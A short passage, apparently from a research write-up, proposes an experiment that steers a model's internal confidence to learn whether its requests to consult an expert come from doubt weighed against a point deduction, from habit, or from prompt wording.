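Steering could help separate these causes if the model could consult a real expert for varying point deductions. The experimenter would derive the steering pattern for confidence from questions with no option to ask, then raise and lower confidence both when help is worth the deduction and when asking can only lose points. A model that weighs doubt against the deduction should respond to steering in the first case and never ask in the second. If lowering confidence produced more requests even when asking was sure to lose points, doubt would be driving them regardless of the deduction.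 If steering made no difference and the model kept asking, a habit or the wording of the prompt would be the likelier cause. The consultation study's models would suit this test because that study has already traced the effect of cost wording by copying internal states between runs.
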